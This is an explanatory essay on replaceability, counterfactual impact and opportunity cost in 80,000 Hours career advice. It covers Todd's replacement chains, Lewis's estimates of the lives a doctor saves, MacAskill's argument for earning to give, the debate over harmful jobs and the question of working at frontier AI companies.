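# Opportunity cost, counterfactual impact and replaceability in 80,000 Hours career advice

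## The argument in its first form, 2011 to 2013

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice on how to do good with a career. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in 2011 when, by the organisation's account, both were close to finishing their degrees at Oxford and had not yet settled on careers. It was called High Impact Careers for about the first year, according to the *80,000 Hours* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement of people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. The present name is roughly the number of hours in a working life, at forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. The early posts dealt with doctors, charity workers and bankers, and applied to all of them the founders' claim that the value of taking a job is only the good that would not have happened if you had not taken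 it.

Todd introduced the idea with an imagined car crash in *Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours post. You come round to find your mother badly hurt and the paramedics just arriving. You push them aside and give her first aid yourself. She lives, but with permanent damage to her spine, and she would have recovered fully if the paramedics had treated her. You saved her life but left her worse off than if you had done nothing. The counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise, and Todd complained that ordinary careers advice ignored it.

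His standard example for careers, which he repeats in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had not taken the post, someone else would probably have filled it and done most of the same operations, so the surgeon's career choice probably saved fewer than the 100 lives it seems to have saved.

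Suppose the other surgeon would have saved 90 of the 100. Your *direct impact*, the good you visibly do in the job, is 100 lives. Your *counterfactual impact* is what happens with you in the job minus what would happen if you were not available for it. Here it is 10 lives, assuming for now that only the surgeon changes. *Replaceability* is the extent to which the good or harm of a job would come about without you. The *replaceability factor* measures this by dividing counterfactual impact by direct impact, which gives 0.1 here. A factor of 0 means you are fully replaceable, and 1 means you are not replaceable at all. The *opportunity cost* of the job is the counterfactual impact of the best option you give up by taking it.

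The factor can also be negative. In *Replaceability*, Jeff Kaufman, blogging as jefftk (2012), estimated that a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, saves about 4,000 lives. If her replacement would have saved 4,000, a surgeon who saves 4,400 adds 400, but one who saves 3,600 is "effectively killing 400 people". She would never know it, because she doesn't meet the patients that only her replacement would have saved. Kaufman pointed out that people tend to overrate their own ability, so they should not simply assume they would do better than their replacement.

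### The job without you, and you without the job

Replaceability is about what would happen in a job without you, while opportunity cost is about what you would do instead. The word "counterfactual" makes the two easy to confuse. A surgeon whose 100 patients would all die without her is not replaceable at all, but she should still leave if she could save 150 people some other way. A surgeon who saves only 10 lives beyond what a replacement would save is right to stay if his best alternative would add 4. So a low replaceability factor is no reason to turn down a job until you know what your alternatives are.

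Sebastian Farquhar, who alongside Todd wrote the posts that introduced the idea, kept the two questions apart in *The replaceability effect*, an 80,000 Hours post of March 2012 about investment banking. Most of it compares a banker who gives away half his pay with whoever would otherwise have had the job. Farquhar then adds that you also have to think about what you would do if you declined, and calls this "pretty obvious". It is, but it is easy to bias the comparison by discounting only one of the jobs for replaceability. You would be keeping someone out of the other job too, as Farquhar partly noticed. If you would save 8 lives there and someone else would save 5 in your absence, the opportunity cost is 3, leaving aside what that person would do if you took the job.

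In the early posts, Todd reasoned that careers people think of as ethical are very competitive, so if you don't take the job someone else will, and the runner-up is likely to be nearly as good as you. Unless you have some special talent, the difference you make is therefore "almost zero", a claim the organisation took back in 2015. 80,000 Hours' *The Road Less Travelled* (2012) advised readers to look for work that nobody else would do. Its main example was the treatment of neglected tropical diseases. Drug companies were giving the medicine away, and distributing it cost 50p per person per year, yet the diseases had been overlooked because they seldom kill and rarely affect westerners. By the same reasoning the post favoured "professional philanthropy", soon better known as *earning to give*, which meant taking a better-paid job than you otherwise would and donating much of the extra income.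 Plenty of people want charity jobs, but very few high earners give away a large share of their pay. MacAskill (2014) made a version of this argument to philosophers.

The reasoning that leads to "almost zero" has a gap. Stiff competition for a job is evidence that the runner-up would have done it about as well as you, but it isn't evidence of what the runner-up does after losing it to you.

### Todd's thesis and the chain of replacements

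Todd worked on that gap in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd 2012). The AI-generated abstract posted with the thesis outlines the argument. The obvious way to assess a job is to compare what you would do in it with what your replacement would do. Todd called this the Simple Analysis and objected that it ignores the Iteration Effect. The displaced candidate, who would have had the job if you had not taken it, does something else, which may displace another person, and so on. A Sophisticated Analysis adds up the effects at every step.

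The answers can differ widely, as in this invented case. You take job 1 and save 10 lives, where P would have saved 9. P takes job 2 instead and saves 6, where Q would have saved 5. Q then takes job 3, which would otherwise be empty, and saves 4.

| | If you take job 1 | If you are not available |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | You save 10 | P saves 9 |
| Job 2 | P saves 6 | Q saves 5 |
| Job 3 | Q saves 4 | Nobody: 0 |
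| Total | 20 | 14 |

Your direct impact is 10. The Simple Analysis counts only 1 of that as added by you. The full count gives you a counterfactual impact of 20 minus 14, or 6, and so a replaceability factor of 0.6. The gains from the three jobs are 1, 1 and 4, so most of the total comes from the last job in the chain.

The opportunity cost is the value of your best alternative, counted in the same full way. If it is 3 lives, taking job 1 leaves the world 3 lives better off. Someone who stopped at the Simple Analysis would have compared 1 with 3 and turned the job down.

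Your impact depends heavily on where the chain stops. If job 3 is removed, so that Q ends up with nothing useful to do, the totals become 16 and 14, and your impact falls from 6 to 2 although you are exactly as good as before. Labour economists study the same cascade from the other end. The Philadelphia Fed's *The propagation of vacancy chains and their impact on labor market dynamics* describes chains in which an expanding firm poaches a worker, the firm that lost her hires from a third, and so on until somebody who was unemployed or working at a shrinking firm fills a post. Farquhar had also noticed the chain, but set it aside because he thought banking was so competitive that all the effects were small. That doesn't follow, because competition narrows the difference between you and P but doesn't affect the later steps.

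Hardly anyone can carry out the Sophisticated Analysis. Erich Grunewald, in *Impact above Replacement* (2022), calls this kind of total comparison the God view. It is perhaps the right standard, but it needs perfect information. A more modest point is still usable in practice. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* notes that it can be worth taking a role in which you are no better than your replacement if doing so frees that person for something else, a move that could never make sense on the Simple Analysis.

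Todd's thesis also made a moral claim, the Dominance Thesis, which holds that the job-related consequences of a career choice are morally relevant and typically determine which option is ethically preferable. This claim concerns which kind of reason outweighs the others, and it leaves open how replaceable people are. So Todd could later say, without contradicting himself, that he had treated the importance of replaceability as highly uncertain in his thesis.

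Todd considered two main objections. One is that there are side constraints, meaning things a person must not do whatever the results. The other is that taking a dubious job sends a harmful signal. He answered both by saying that the consequences of a career can be large enough to outweigh them. This is a fair reply to the objection about signalling, because a signal is itself a consequence and can be weighed against the others. It answers the objection about side constraints only for people who already accept that enough good can override a constraint, not for those who think constraints are absolute.

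### How much good does one more doctor do?

80,000 Hours chose to measure the impact of doctors, whose jobs make as obvious a difference as anyone's. Gregory Lewis had written on his medical school application, at 17, that he wanted to help others, and he later wanted to know whether medicine had been a good choice. 80,000 Hours published his answer as a three-part series in 2012, and the same text is on his own site as *How many lives does a doctor save?* (Lewis, 2015).

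Lewis first estimated the impact of the average doctor. The researcher John Bunker had used clinical trials to estimate how much treatments for the most common diseases help, then scaled the results up to the whole population. Bunker credited medical care with 5 to 5.5 years of the rise in life expectancy since 1900, minus 0.5 to 1 year for the illness medicine causes, plus five years free of disability. Lewis turned this into seven quality-adjusted life years per person (a QALY is one year of healthy life). He multiplied that by the UK's 62.6 million people and divided by its roughly 172,000 doctors, which gave about 2,600 QALYs, or roughly 90 lives, per doctor.

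Lewis treated that estimate as an upper bound because treatments work better in trials than in ordinary practice, and because the calculation attributes none of the benefit to nurses, scientists or cleaners. He does not mention that the estimate is also generous because it compares benefits people receive over an eighty-year life with a career of forty-odd years, which alone nearly doubles the result.

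The average is in any case the wrong number for somebody deciding whether to become a doctor. Health services do the most valuable things first, so an extra doctor takes on work that was previously not quite valuable enough for anyone to do. Lewis later said that he left no "Greg-shaped hole" when he stopped practising, because his colleagues took over the most important things he would have done and dropped the least important of their own. The same happens in the invented chain if ability makes no difference. If the three jobs are worth 9, 5 and 4 lives no matter who does them, your arrival adds 4 lives, the value of the last job to be filled.

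To estimate this, Lewis compared countries. Life expectancy rises steeply with the first few doctors and levels off beyond about one per thousand people; the UK had 2.7. He estimated from the fitted curve that one more doctor in the UK would add 950 QALYs over a career. But rich countries have better food and sanitation as well as more doctors. To account for this, he ran a regression on wealthy OECD countries that included income and health spending, which gave about 670. World Health Organization data on death and disability gave 645. He settled on 760 QALYs, or 25 lives, with a 95% confidence interval of 600 to 920. That interval is hard to believe, because the effect of doctors in his own regression was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

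Todd wrote the part on replacement. If more people are willing to be doctors, the health service can pay a little less and hire a few more, so each newcomer partly adds to the number of doctors and partly displaces someone else. Todd assumed an elasticity of demand of 0.5 (employers hire 0.5% more doctors when pay falls by 1%) and an elasticity of supply of 0.75, and concluded that each newcomer adds 0.6 of a doctor and displaces 0.4. He seems to have swapped these figures. The standard formula divides the demand elasticity by the sum of the two elasticities, which gives 0.4 added and 0.6 displaced. As Todd acknowledged, the estimate is rough because rules on pay and training places keep this market out of equilibrium. Commenting on Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, he gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

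Todd then allowed for differences in skill. If selection works, the people a newcomer displaces should be weaker than average. He supposed that they come from the bottom tenth and do about 55% of an average doctor's work, which raises an average newcomer's contribution to roughly 0.8 of a doctor, or 600 QALYs (20 lives) over a career. Correcting the swapped elasticities lowers this to about 510 QALYs, a fairly small change because losing weak doctors does little harm. So most of the fall from 2,600 to 600 QALYs comes from diminishing returns, and rather little from displacing another applicant.

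Lewis (2023) rewrote the series and lowered its estimates again. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)* puts more weight on how little medicine contributed to modern gains in health (deaths from tuberculosis had dropped by about 80% before an effective drug existed) and estimates that the average UK doctor saves 70 lives. The series now measures health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count years lost to death or illness, so fewer is better. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, a population of 100,000 loses 26,678 DALYs a year with 300 doctors and 26,673 with 301. The difference of five DALYs a year adds up to 200 over forty years, or about seven lives.

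Lewis then controlled for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality. The estimate halved to around 100 DALYs, or a few lives, and was again not statistically significant. He thought it should be reduced by at least half again because other staff share the credit. For anyone who has not yet started training, he thought it should be reduced by at least another half, because medical schools have a more or less fixed number of places and an extra applicant mostly changes who gets in. That leaves one or two lives saved over a whole career.

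He expects better analysis to lower the figure further. But neither version of the study includes Todd's Iteration Effect, the good that displaced applicants go on to do elsewhere, and including it would raise the figure. Someone who just misses a place at medical school may become a pharmacist or a teacher, and on the Sophisticated Analysis some of the good she does in that job counts towards the impact of the person who took her place, though nobody has estimated how much.

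The result is also specific to rich countries. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)* estimates that one more doctor averts 2.5 DALYs a year in the UK, 14 in India, 62 in Kenya and 141 in Burundi, which has about 10 doctors per 100,000 people. Lewis considers the estimates for poorer countries less reliable than the British figures, partly because those countries may have a greater need for sanitation and food, or for health workers with less training than doctors. Even within Britain, the estimate holds only if other people's choices stay the same. If everyone who read it gave up on medicine, an additional doctor would do much more good.

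In both versions, Lewis compared his work with his donations. In the 2012 series, he estimated that a doctor who gives away 10% of his salary does about 30 times as much good through donations as through work. By 2023, the cost of saving a life through the best charities had risen to around $5,000, but Lewis still estimated that his first year's donations had done more than ten times as much good as his first year of work as a doctor. The opportunity cost of his medical career was the best other career open to him, not the donations, since a doctor can do both and the salary pays for the donations. He considered moving into a lucrative specialty to give more, but eventually left clinical practice to work on preventing biological catastrophes.

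## MacAskill's 2014 paper and the dispute over harmful jobs

MacAskill presented the argument to academic philosophers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, which was published online in June 2013 and in print in 2014. Philosophers had written little about choosing a career, and mostly about whether it is permissible to take a job that isn't altruistic at all. MacAskill wanted to rank the altruistic options. He called one career "ethically preferable" to another if there is more altruistic reason to choose it, and left open whether anyone is obliged to choose the preferable career.

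MacAskill defended two claims. The *Weak Claim* is that earning to give in a "morally innocuous" career is typically preferable to working for a charity. The *Strong Claim* is that earning to give in a "morally controversial" career is often preferable to earning to give in an innocuous career that pays less. A career is controversial if there are strong *non-consequentialist* reasons against it, meaning reasons that don't depend on the total of good and harm, such as a duty not to hurt one person in order to help another. MacAskill counted engineering, pharmacy, flying planes and entrepreneurship as largely innocuous, and gave oil, arms and some kinds of finance as examples of controversial careers.

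### Sophie and the estimate of 40

In MacAskill's example, Sophie is a graduate with two job offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year. Or she can take a job that pays $150,000 on average, give away two thirds of it and live on the same $50,000. MacAskill gave four arguments for the higher-paying job.

The *financial discrepancy* argument is that Sophie's $100,000 a year would pay for two charity workers, one to replace her and one more. The *fungibility* argument is that money can go to any cause, while a worker can only go where there is a place for her. MacAskill cited the Disease Control Priorities Project, which found that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good for the same money as the median one. On that figure, half a charity salary given to the best programme does 30 times as much good as a whole salary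 spent at the median. The *uncertainty* argument is that the best cause in thirty years' time will probably not be the one that looks best now, and a donor can move her money from poverty to green technology far more easily than a charity worker can move herself.

The fourth argument is *replaceability*, which the early 80,000 Hours posts had made in much the same way. In MacAskill's example, Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity, only one more than the runner-up would, whereas nearly all the money she donates would not otherwise have been given.

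MacAskill guessed, conservatively as he thought, that a typical graduate could make 40 times as much difference by donating. She funds 2 workers at a charity 10 times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. Half the good she would have done there would have happened anyway, which doubles the ratio again: 2 × 10 × 2 = 40. The uncertainty argument has no number in this sum. (Had he used Sophie's own case, where nine tenths of the work would have happened anyway, the answer would have been 200.)

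Replaceability, the first word of the paper's title, accounts for only a factor of 2 in the estimate of 40. Most of the estimate comes from the assumption that Sophie can give to a charity ten times better than the one she could work for. That may be true for someone whose skills the best charities can't use. But a doctor who has found the best health charity to give to can also apply to work there, and if it hires her, the estimate falls to 4.

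MacAskill also left out the displaced candidate. He granted in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than he had described, and set this aside because it would not affect the basic philosophical point. It does affect the number. Count the work of one charity doctor as 1, so that Sophie's replacement does 0.5, and make each of these changes on top of the last:

| Assumption | Good done by donating, as a multiple of good done by working |
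|---|---|
| MacAskill's figures | 40 |
| Sophie could work at an equally good charity | 4 |
| The displaced candidate adds 0.5 in some other job | 2 |
| The two workers Sophie pays for each leave work worth 0.5 | 1 |

The values in the last two rows are invented, but MacAskill's calculation implicitly sets both at zero. The people a donation pays for were doing something before, just as the person Sophie beats to a job does something afterwards. The Weak Claim could still hold, since Sophie might face a much wider salary gap or find that no good charity wants her, but it depends heavily on Sophie's situation. MacAskill accepted that it also depends on the state of the world, since if everyone followed his advice, there would be no charity workers left to fund.

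### Jobs that do harm

The Strong Claim drew more criticism. MacAskill had been recommending corporate law as a way to earn money to donate, and critics replied that corporate lawyers help big business at the expense of the poor. On a Harvard law school blog, MacAskill (2013) assumed that these critics were not claiming that a lawyer who donates does more harm than good overall. The remaining objection is that it is wrong to harm some people for the sake of others, even when the benefits outweigh the harms. The standard example in philosophy is a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five. In the paper, MacAskill described two conditions under which a controversial job is not like the surgeon's act.

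One is that the job leaves nobody worse off. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. The company adds to climate change, which harms everyone a little, but if she refuses the job, someone else will do it and the company will emit just as much. She may even emit less, since she cares about the harm and MacAskill supposed that the typical engineer does not. Her donations, meanwhile, make other people better off. MacAskill compared this to Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who can save nineteen people by killing a twentieth who will die anyway. Williams told the story to attack utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. But he thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should kill the man, and objected only that utilitarians find the answer too easy.

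The engineer's case is weaker than Jim's. MacAskill argued that controversial careers pay well because fewer people want them, but also that somebody else would take the job because there are other applicants. Both can be true if the pay is high enough to attract many applicants, but each refusal matters more when people are more reluctant to take the job. Todd's elasticities for doctors, with the swap corrected, imply that each newcomer adds 0.4 of a worker. If the same were true of petrochemical engineers, Sophie would add 0.4 of an engineer's emissions. The argument could still hold if she gave enough to climate charities to cancel those emissions, because one tonne of CO2 does the same harm as another.

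MacAskill was also inconsistent about ability. He assumed that Sophie would do better than her replacement at the charity, because charities select good people. Oil companies select good people too, and a good engineer may well help produce more oil.

The other condition covers jobs that do make particular people worse off. A trader who speculates on wheat can make its price more volatile and so hurt the global poor, and her trades will hurt different people from the ones her replacement would have hurt. MacAskill defends her by arguing that she doesn't intend the harm, since she wants the money to give it away and would happily earn it some other way. If she does less harm than her replacement would, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and she has a reason to take the job even if it pays no more than a harmless one. If she does as much harm or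 more, she is like a bomber pilot who destroys a munitions factory knowing that some civilians will die. The good must then be much greater than the harm, and MacAskill agrees that killing 100 civilians to save 101 would not be right.

MacAskill's real-life case was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them unproductive, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill thought that any harm-based objection to controversial careers has to explain why Schindler acted well, and that this would be very hard to do. It isn't that hard, because Schindler faced an emergency, saved people from being murdered, and was able to sabotage the work, whereas somebody who is earning to give has to do the job well enough to keep the salary.

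### Where the argument stops

MacAskill did not defend "reprehensible" careers, such as those of hit men, concentration camp guards, drug dealers and child traffickers. He said that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, that it would discredit philanthropy, and that the non-consequentialist reasons against it are much stronger. *If you want to do the most good*, a July 2015 post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, disputes the first two reasons and concludes that the replaceability argument "has no moral limit to what it can justify". The post points out that people who do terrible things usually think of themselves as good. Pablo Escobar, for example, built schools and health centres. It also argues that reputation does not distinguish banking from drug dealing, since bankers had a poor reputation after 2008 while many Mexican teenagers admired drug dealers.

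MacAskill's third reason rules out the hit man, who kills as a means to getting paid, but it less clearly rules out the drug dealer. A dealer who gives his profits to charity doesn't intend his customers' deaths any more than the wheat speculator intends hunger, and someone else would sell the drugs if he stopped. By the paper's two conditions, his job looks controversial rather than reprehensible.

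In the comments on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a clearer distinction between reprehensible and controversial careers. On his account, reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights, while controversial ones do harm only indirectly, and replaceability matters only for controversial careers. The author replied with an example of ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill. All ten are guilty, though none killed the victim alone. The example shows that dividing a harm among several people doesn't excuse it, but the hit men intend the death, unlike Chappell's bankers, who intend no such harm.

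She also had a more practical objection, which applies even to someone who cares only about results. A banker can easily count the lives saved by his donations but can hardly estimate his share of the damage done by a financial crisis, so he is likely to overestimate the good he does.

Michael Cholbi set a different limit in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*. He thought a job wrong in itself if it involves killing, swindling, violating rights or causing significant harm. Outside that range, he thought people need only do their fair share of good, and he used replaceability to loosen that duty. His biochemist Gina can turn down a job lobbying for a life-saving drug because several of her classmates could do it equally well. This is compatible with the Weak Claim, which is about what is better, not what is required. But his limit on harmful jobs conflicts with the Strong Claim wherever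 the controversial job does significant harm.

### Integrity, burnout and corruption

Another of Williams's characters, George, is deeply opposed to chemical weapons. He is offered a job at a factory that makes them, and if he refuses, it will go to someone who would do the work far more zealously. Williams argued that George's commitments still give him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill granted this, but thought that many people are not in George's position. Some have no deep commitment against oil or finance, and young people may not have formed such commitments. Others have commitments based on a mistake. A climate campaigner hates oil companies because people who work for them usually harm the climate, so if working for one would help the climate, integrity requires her to change her mind. Friedrich Engels hated his job in a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx, which MacAskill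 considered a mark of unusual integrity.

Engels is a good example of someone committed to a result. But some people are committed to taking no part in something, whatever the result, and MacAskill's reply doesn't show that they are mistaken.

He also considered three practical objections. People might burn out in jobs they hate, so he suggested joining a community of like-minded people and visiting the projects they fund. They might fail to get lucrative jobs, so he suggested applying to medicine or aviation if finance is out of reach. Rich colleagues might change them so much that they keep the money, so he suggested making a public promise or even a legally binding deed to give. He added that people could try a lucrative career for a year or two with little to lose. These replies are sensible, but the estimate should still account for the risks. If only half of those who set out to give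 keep it up, the 40 becomes 20 and the 4 becomes 2.

### The rule against harmful jobs

By June 2017 the advice had changed. In 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, MacAskill and Todd argue that it is a mistake "in the vast majority of cases" to take a job that directly does serious harm, even if the benefits seem greater. The job may violate people's rights. It may also do hidden damage to the worker's character, the worker's motivation and the reputation of any movement the worker belongs to, even if the worker is replaceable. MacAskill and Todd add that people who expect to do great good by doing some harm have usually overestimated the good, that even a convinced consequentialist might be wrong about ethics (fewer than a quarter of the 931 philosophers in one survey leaned towards consequentialism), and that there is often a similar, harmless job that is almost as good.

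That last reason makes the Strong Claim much less relevant in practice, because the claim matters only when the harmful job pays much better than any harmless one. The paper had classed arms companies as controversial and so open to defence, but the article lists weapons development among the jobs whose harm donations probably can't make up for, along with factory farming, marketing cigarettes and possibly oil and gas. The article also uses the example of Schindler, this time as an exception that an emergency can justify.

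The rule allows exceptions when the benefits are large enough relative to the harm. Todd and MacAskill had the impression that many philosophers would allow a serious harm if the benefits were 100 times as large, though some would accept 10 times and others would require 1,000. If the harm is only a side-effect, 2 to 5 times may be enough.

They tried this on a financier who earns $200,000 and gives $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation. They valued each dollar given there at 80 times a dollar given to a random American, which makes the donations worth $4 million. They compared this with an estimate of about $70,000 a year for the harm that finance workers do to the American economy. The ratio of benefit to harm is about 57, which is below 100 but comfortably high if the harm is a side-effect. The ratio also depends on who bears the harm. They valued a dollar given to the very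 poor at 20 times a dollar given to an American, so if the same $70,000 loss fell on the very poor, as with the wheat speculator, the harm would be worth $1.4 million and the ratio would be just under 3.

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person to earn to give. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, saying he aimed to give the money away, and 80,000 Hours featured him on its website. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* still describes him as "now charged with fraud", but a jury convicted him on seven counts in November 2023 and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). He lost his appeal on June 12, 2026, days after applying for a presidential pardon. In September he asked the US Supreme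 Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

Replaceability was no defence for him, because nobody else would have committed that particular fraud if he had stayed away. A rule against harmful careers would not have stopped him at the outset either, because MacAskill had listed entrepreneurship as innocuous. He had also announced his intentions publicly, which MacAskill had proposed as a safeguard against corruption. Such a promise may stop people from keeping their own money, but it does nothing to prevent theft.

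80,000 Hours now defines earning to give as work the donor believes is morally neutral or positive, so the Strong Claim is not part of its advice. It also tells people to avoid clearly wrong actions in any job, and is unsure how much to encourage people to try to become extremely rich. It says that those who do try need formal governance and advisers willing to stand up to them.

### Working at frontier AI companies

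The old dispute has come back over the companies that build the most advanced AI. 80,000 Hours regards an AI-related catastrophe as one of the world's most pressing problems, and thinks that these companies could cause one. It also thinks that some of the best jobs for preventing one are inside them. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the organisation substantially updated in August 2024, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It favours jobs in safety research, security and some kinds of governance. It advises against most of the rest, from making models more powerful to sales and HR, unless you trust the company's leadership enough to want to help it succeed. (80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to the president of Anthropic, one of these companies.)

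Here 80,000 Hours rejects the defence that MacAskill gave the petrochemical engineer. If a company offers you a job, you will probably do it better than the next candidate, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, so hiring another worker increases the work done. Replaceability is also "usually too hard to model" to be given much weight, and it is common sense that you shouldn't do harmful work even if somebody else would. The difficulty of modelling replaceability would also make it a poor reason to dismiss a charity job.

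80,000 Hours is even warier of people who would speed up AI for a few years to learn skills for later safety work. One expert it consulted defended this by noting that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher adds only about a six-thousandth to the field's work, though a six-thousandth of a catastrophe is still a great deal of harm. 80,000 Hours worries that people could use such arguments to justify unethical acts, but it stops short of saying the arguments are never right.

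Others also advise against taking the safety jobs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher would hardly improve the odds.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith defended his decision to leave a large grantmaker and help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought Anthropic was good for the world on balance, but did not base his decision on that. He wrote that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect by default to strengthen it, but that a particular person's work there can still do good. He treated whether such work is permissible as a separate question, and judged that for some people it is.

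Carlsmith also discussed replaceability at the level of whole companies in his post. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is that someone else will build it anyway. He added that, in principle, everyone could hold back until they knew how to do it safely. The petrochemical engineer can't make her rivals for the job agree to refuse it, but a handful of companies and governments might be able to reach a similar agreement. One commenter complained that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of working toward a treaty to restrain the companies, including Anthropic. This objection concerns opportunity cost, which Carlsmith had named as a large part of his own uncertainty.

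In 2026, 80,000 Hours was urging people already at these companies to use their influence while they still had it. Its article *What should you do next?* gives three examples from OpenAI: current employees whose complaints about the company's political activities led it to make commitments, someone who left for a government institute, and someone who left to found a research group.

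## How replaceable is a worker? The correction of 2015 and later estimates

By 2015, Todd had seen some people take harmful jobs, and others turn down useful ones, on the grounds that somebody else would do the same harm or good anyway. He thought this reasoning was usually wrong, and in July he published a correction on the 80,000 Hours website. He wrote that replaceability shows only that your counterfactual impact is smaller than your direct impact, and that people had been reading "smaller" as "close to zero". If the replaceability factor is 0.5, your counterfactual impact is half your direct impact, which is still a lot if the job does a large amount of good or harm.

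Todd thought the factor could easily be that high. An employer who can't have you may find nobody else at the same salary, in which case you aren't replaceable at all. If you were offered the job, you were probably the top candidate, and employers often say the next one is much worse. The runner-up can also do something useful elsewhere, as in the chain of replacements from his thesis. He suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. That is easy to do, though an employer who wants you has a reason to flatter you.

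He still defended the distinction between direct and counterfactual impact. He also still thought replaceability favoured earning to give, but now called this a relatively weak argument. He put more weight on MacAskill's point that money can easily move between causes, on the good research about where to give, and on the fact that some people are unusually well suited to earning.

Todd ended by apologising that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, and had been slow to correct it even after learning that people were misusing it. He worried that this had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours, and thought it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability at all.

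Lila Rieber had described this kind of discouragement earlier the same month in *Everybody's replaceable* (2015). She had planned to save lives by researching infectious diseases, and reading about replaceability was "a gut punch". She concluded that, at best, she would win a research post over applicants about as good as she was. She was deeply depressed for a time and finished a degree she no longer thought useful.

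Rieber considered herself mediocre at lab work, which was a fair reason to look at other careers. Her other reason was the Simple Analysis, which leaves out what the applicants she beat would have gone on to do. By 2015 she was doing a PhD in bioinformatics, and another group had published a much better version of her project while she was still working on it. That is evidence that her work was replaceable, but because the field was so crowded that two groups had the same idea, not because of who got which job.

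She also questioned Todd's claim that donations are "not at all replaceable". She had given to effective altruist organisations and felt some regret when they quickly met or exceeded their fundraising targets. If another donor would have filled the gap, your gift does good only through what that donor does with their money instead.

### How many jobs does one more worker create?

A year before the correction, MacAskill and Todd had asked Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan what economics could tell them about replaceability. According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), each additional person who wants to work in an occupation adds between zero and one jobs to it, depending on how employers and other workers respond to pay.

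Suppose 10,000 people work in an occupation and another 100 decide to join it, which raises the supply of workers by 1%. Take the elasticities Todd had assumed for doctors, 0.5 for demand and 0.75 for supply. Pay then has to fall by 0.8%. At that point employers want 0.4% more workers (0.8 × 0.5) and 0.6% of the existing workers have left (0.8 × 0.75), so the 1% who arrived minus the 0.6% who left also comes to 0.4%. The 100 newcomers have added 40 workers, or 0.4 each, which is what the standard formula gives, with both elasticities as positive numbers:

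share added = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

If supply and demand are equally elastic, the share is 0.5. If the number of posts is fixed, the demand elasticity is 0, and so is the share. If employers will take any number of people at the going rate, the share is close to 1.

A single applicant usually doesn't affect pay. But if 1,000 newcomers lead to 400 extra jobs, the average newcomer adds 0.4 of a job, even if most have no effect and a few happen to cause an employer to hire an extra person.

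O'Keeffe-O'Donovan found little evidence on what the elasticities are in particular occupations. He cited one study that put the elasticity of the supply of nurses to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and another that put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, a supply elasticity of 3.8 would give a share of 0.12, and one of 0.1 would give 0.83. (The supply to one hospital is not the supply to nursing as a whole, so neither is an estimate for nurses.)

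He could only make educated guesses. Bankers and consultants can easily move to other work, so a newcomer probably adds less than half a job. People who work for charities strongly prefer to stay in the sector, so a newcomer there might add between half a job and a whole job. Employers with very specific needs, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, may hire everyone who is good enough and still want more people, in which case a suitable recruit adds nearly a whole job.

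His guess about charities reverses the early 80,000 Hours argument that people in ethical jobs were almost completely replaceable because those jobs were popular. But it depends on charities paying less and hiring more when more people want to work for them. A charity that gets 400 applications and doesn't lower pay is more like the Asian garment factories O'Keeffe-O'Donovan describes, where a minimum wage keeps pay up and an extra applicant lengthens the queue for jobs without increasing hiring.

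### The four parts of the replaceability factor

The share of a job you add is only one of four parts of the replaceability factor. In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd went through all four, partly to show how complicated the analysis is and so discourage people from relying on it.

He began with *diminishing returns*, which had greatly lowered Lewis's estimates for doctors. In a small startup, returns may increase instead, because an extra person lets everyone specialise.

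Todd guessed that *supply and demand* halve a worker's impact on average, a figure his colleague Arden Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". His example of full replaceability was barristers in the UK, whose numbers he believed to be fixed. His example of the opposite extreme was a startup that has 50 staff, could one day have 1,000, and for years hires everyone above a certain standard. But he also said that managers' time limits such a firm, and if that holds up hiring, another good applicant may just have to wait.

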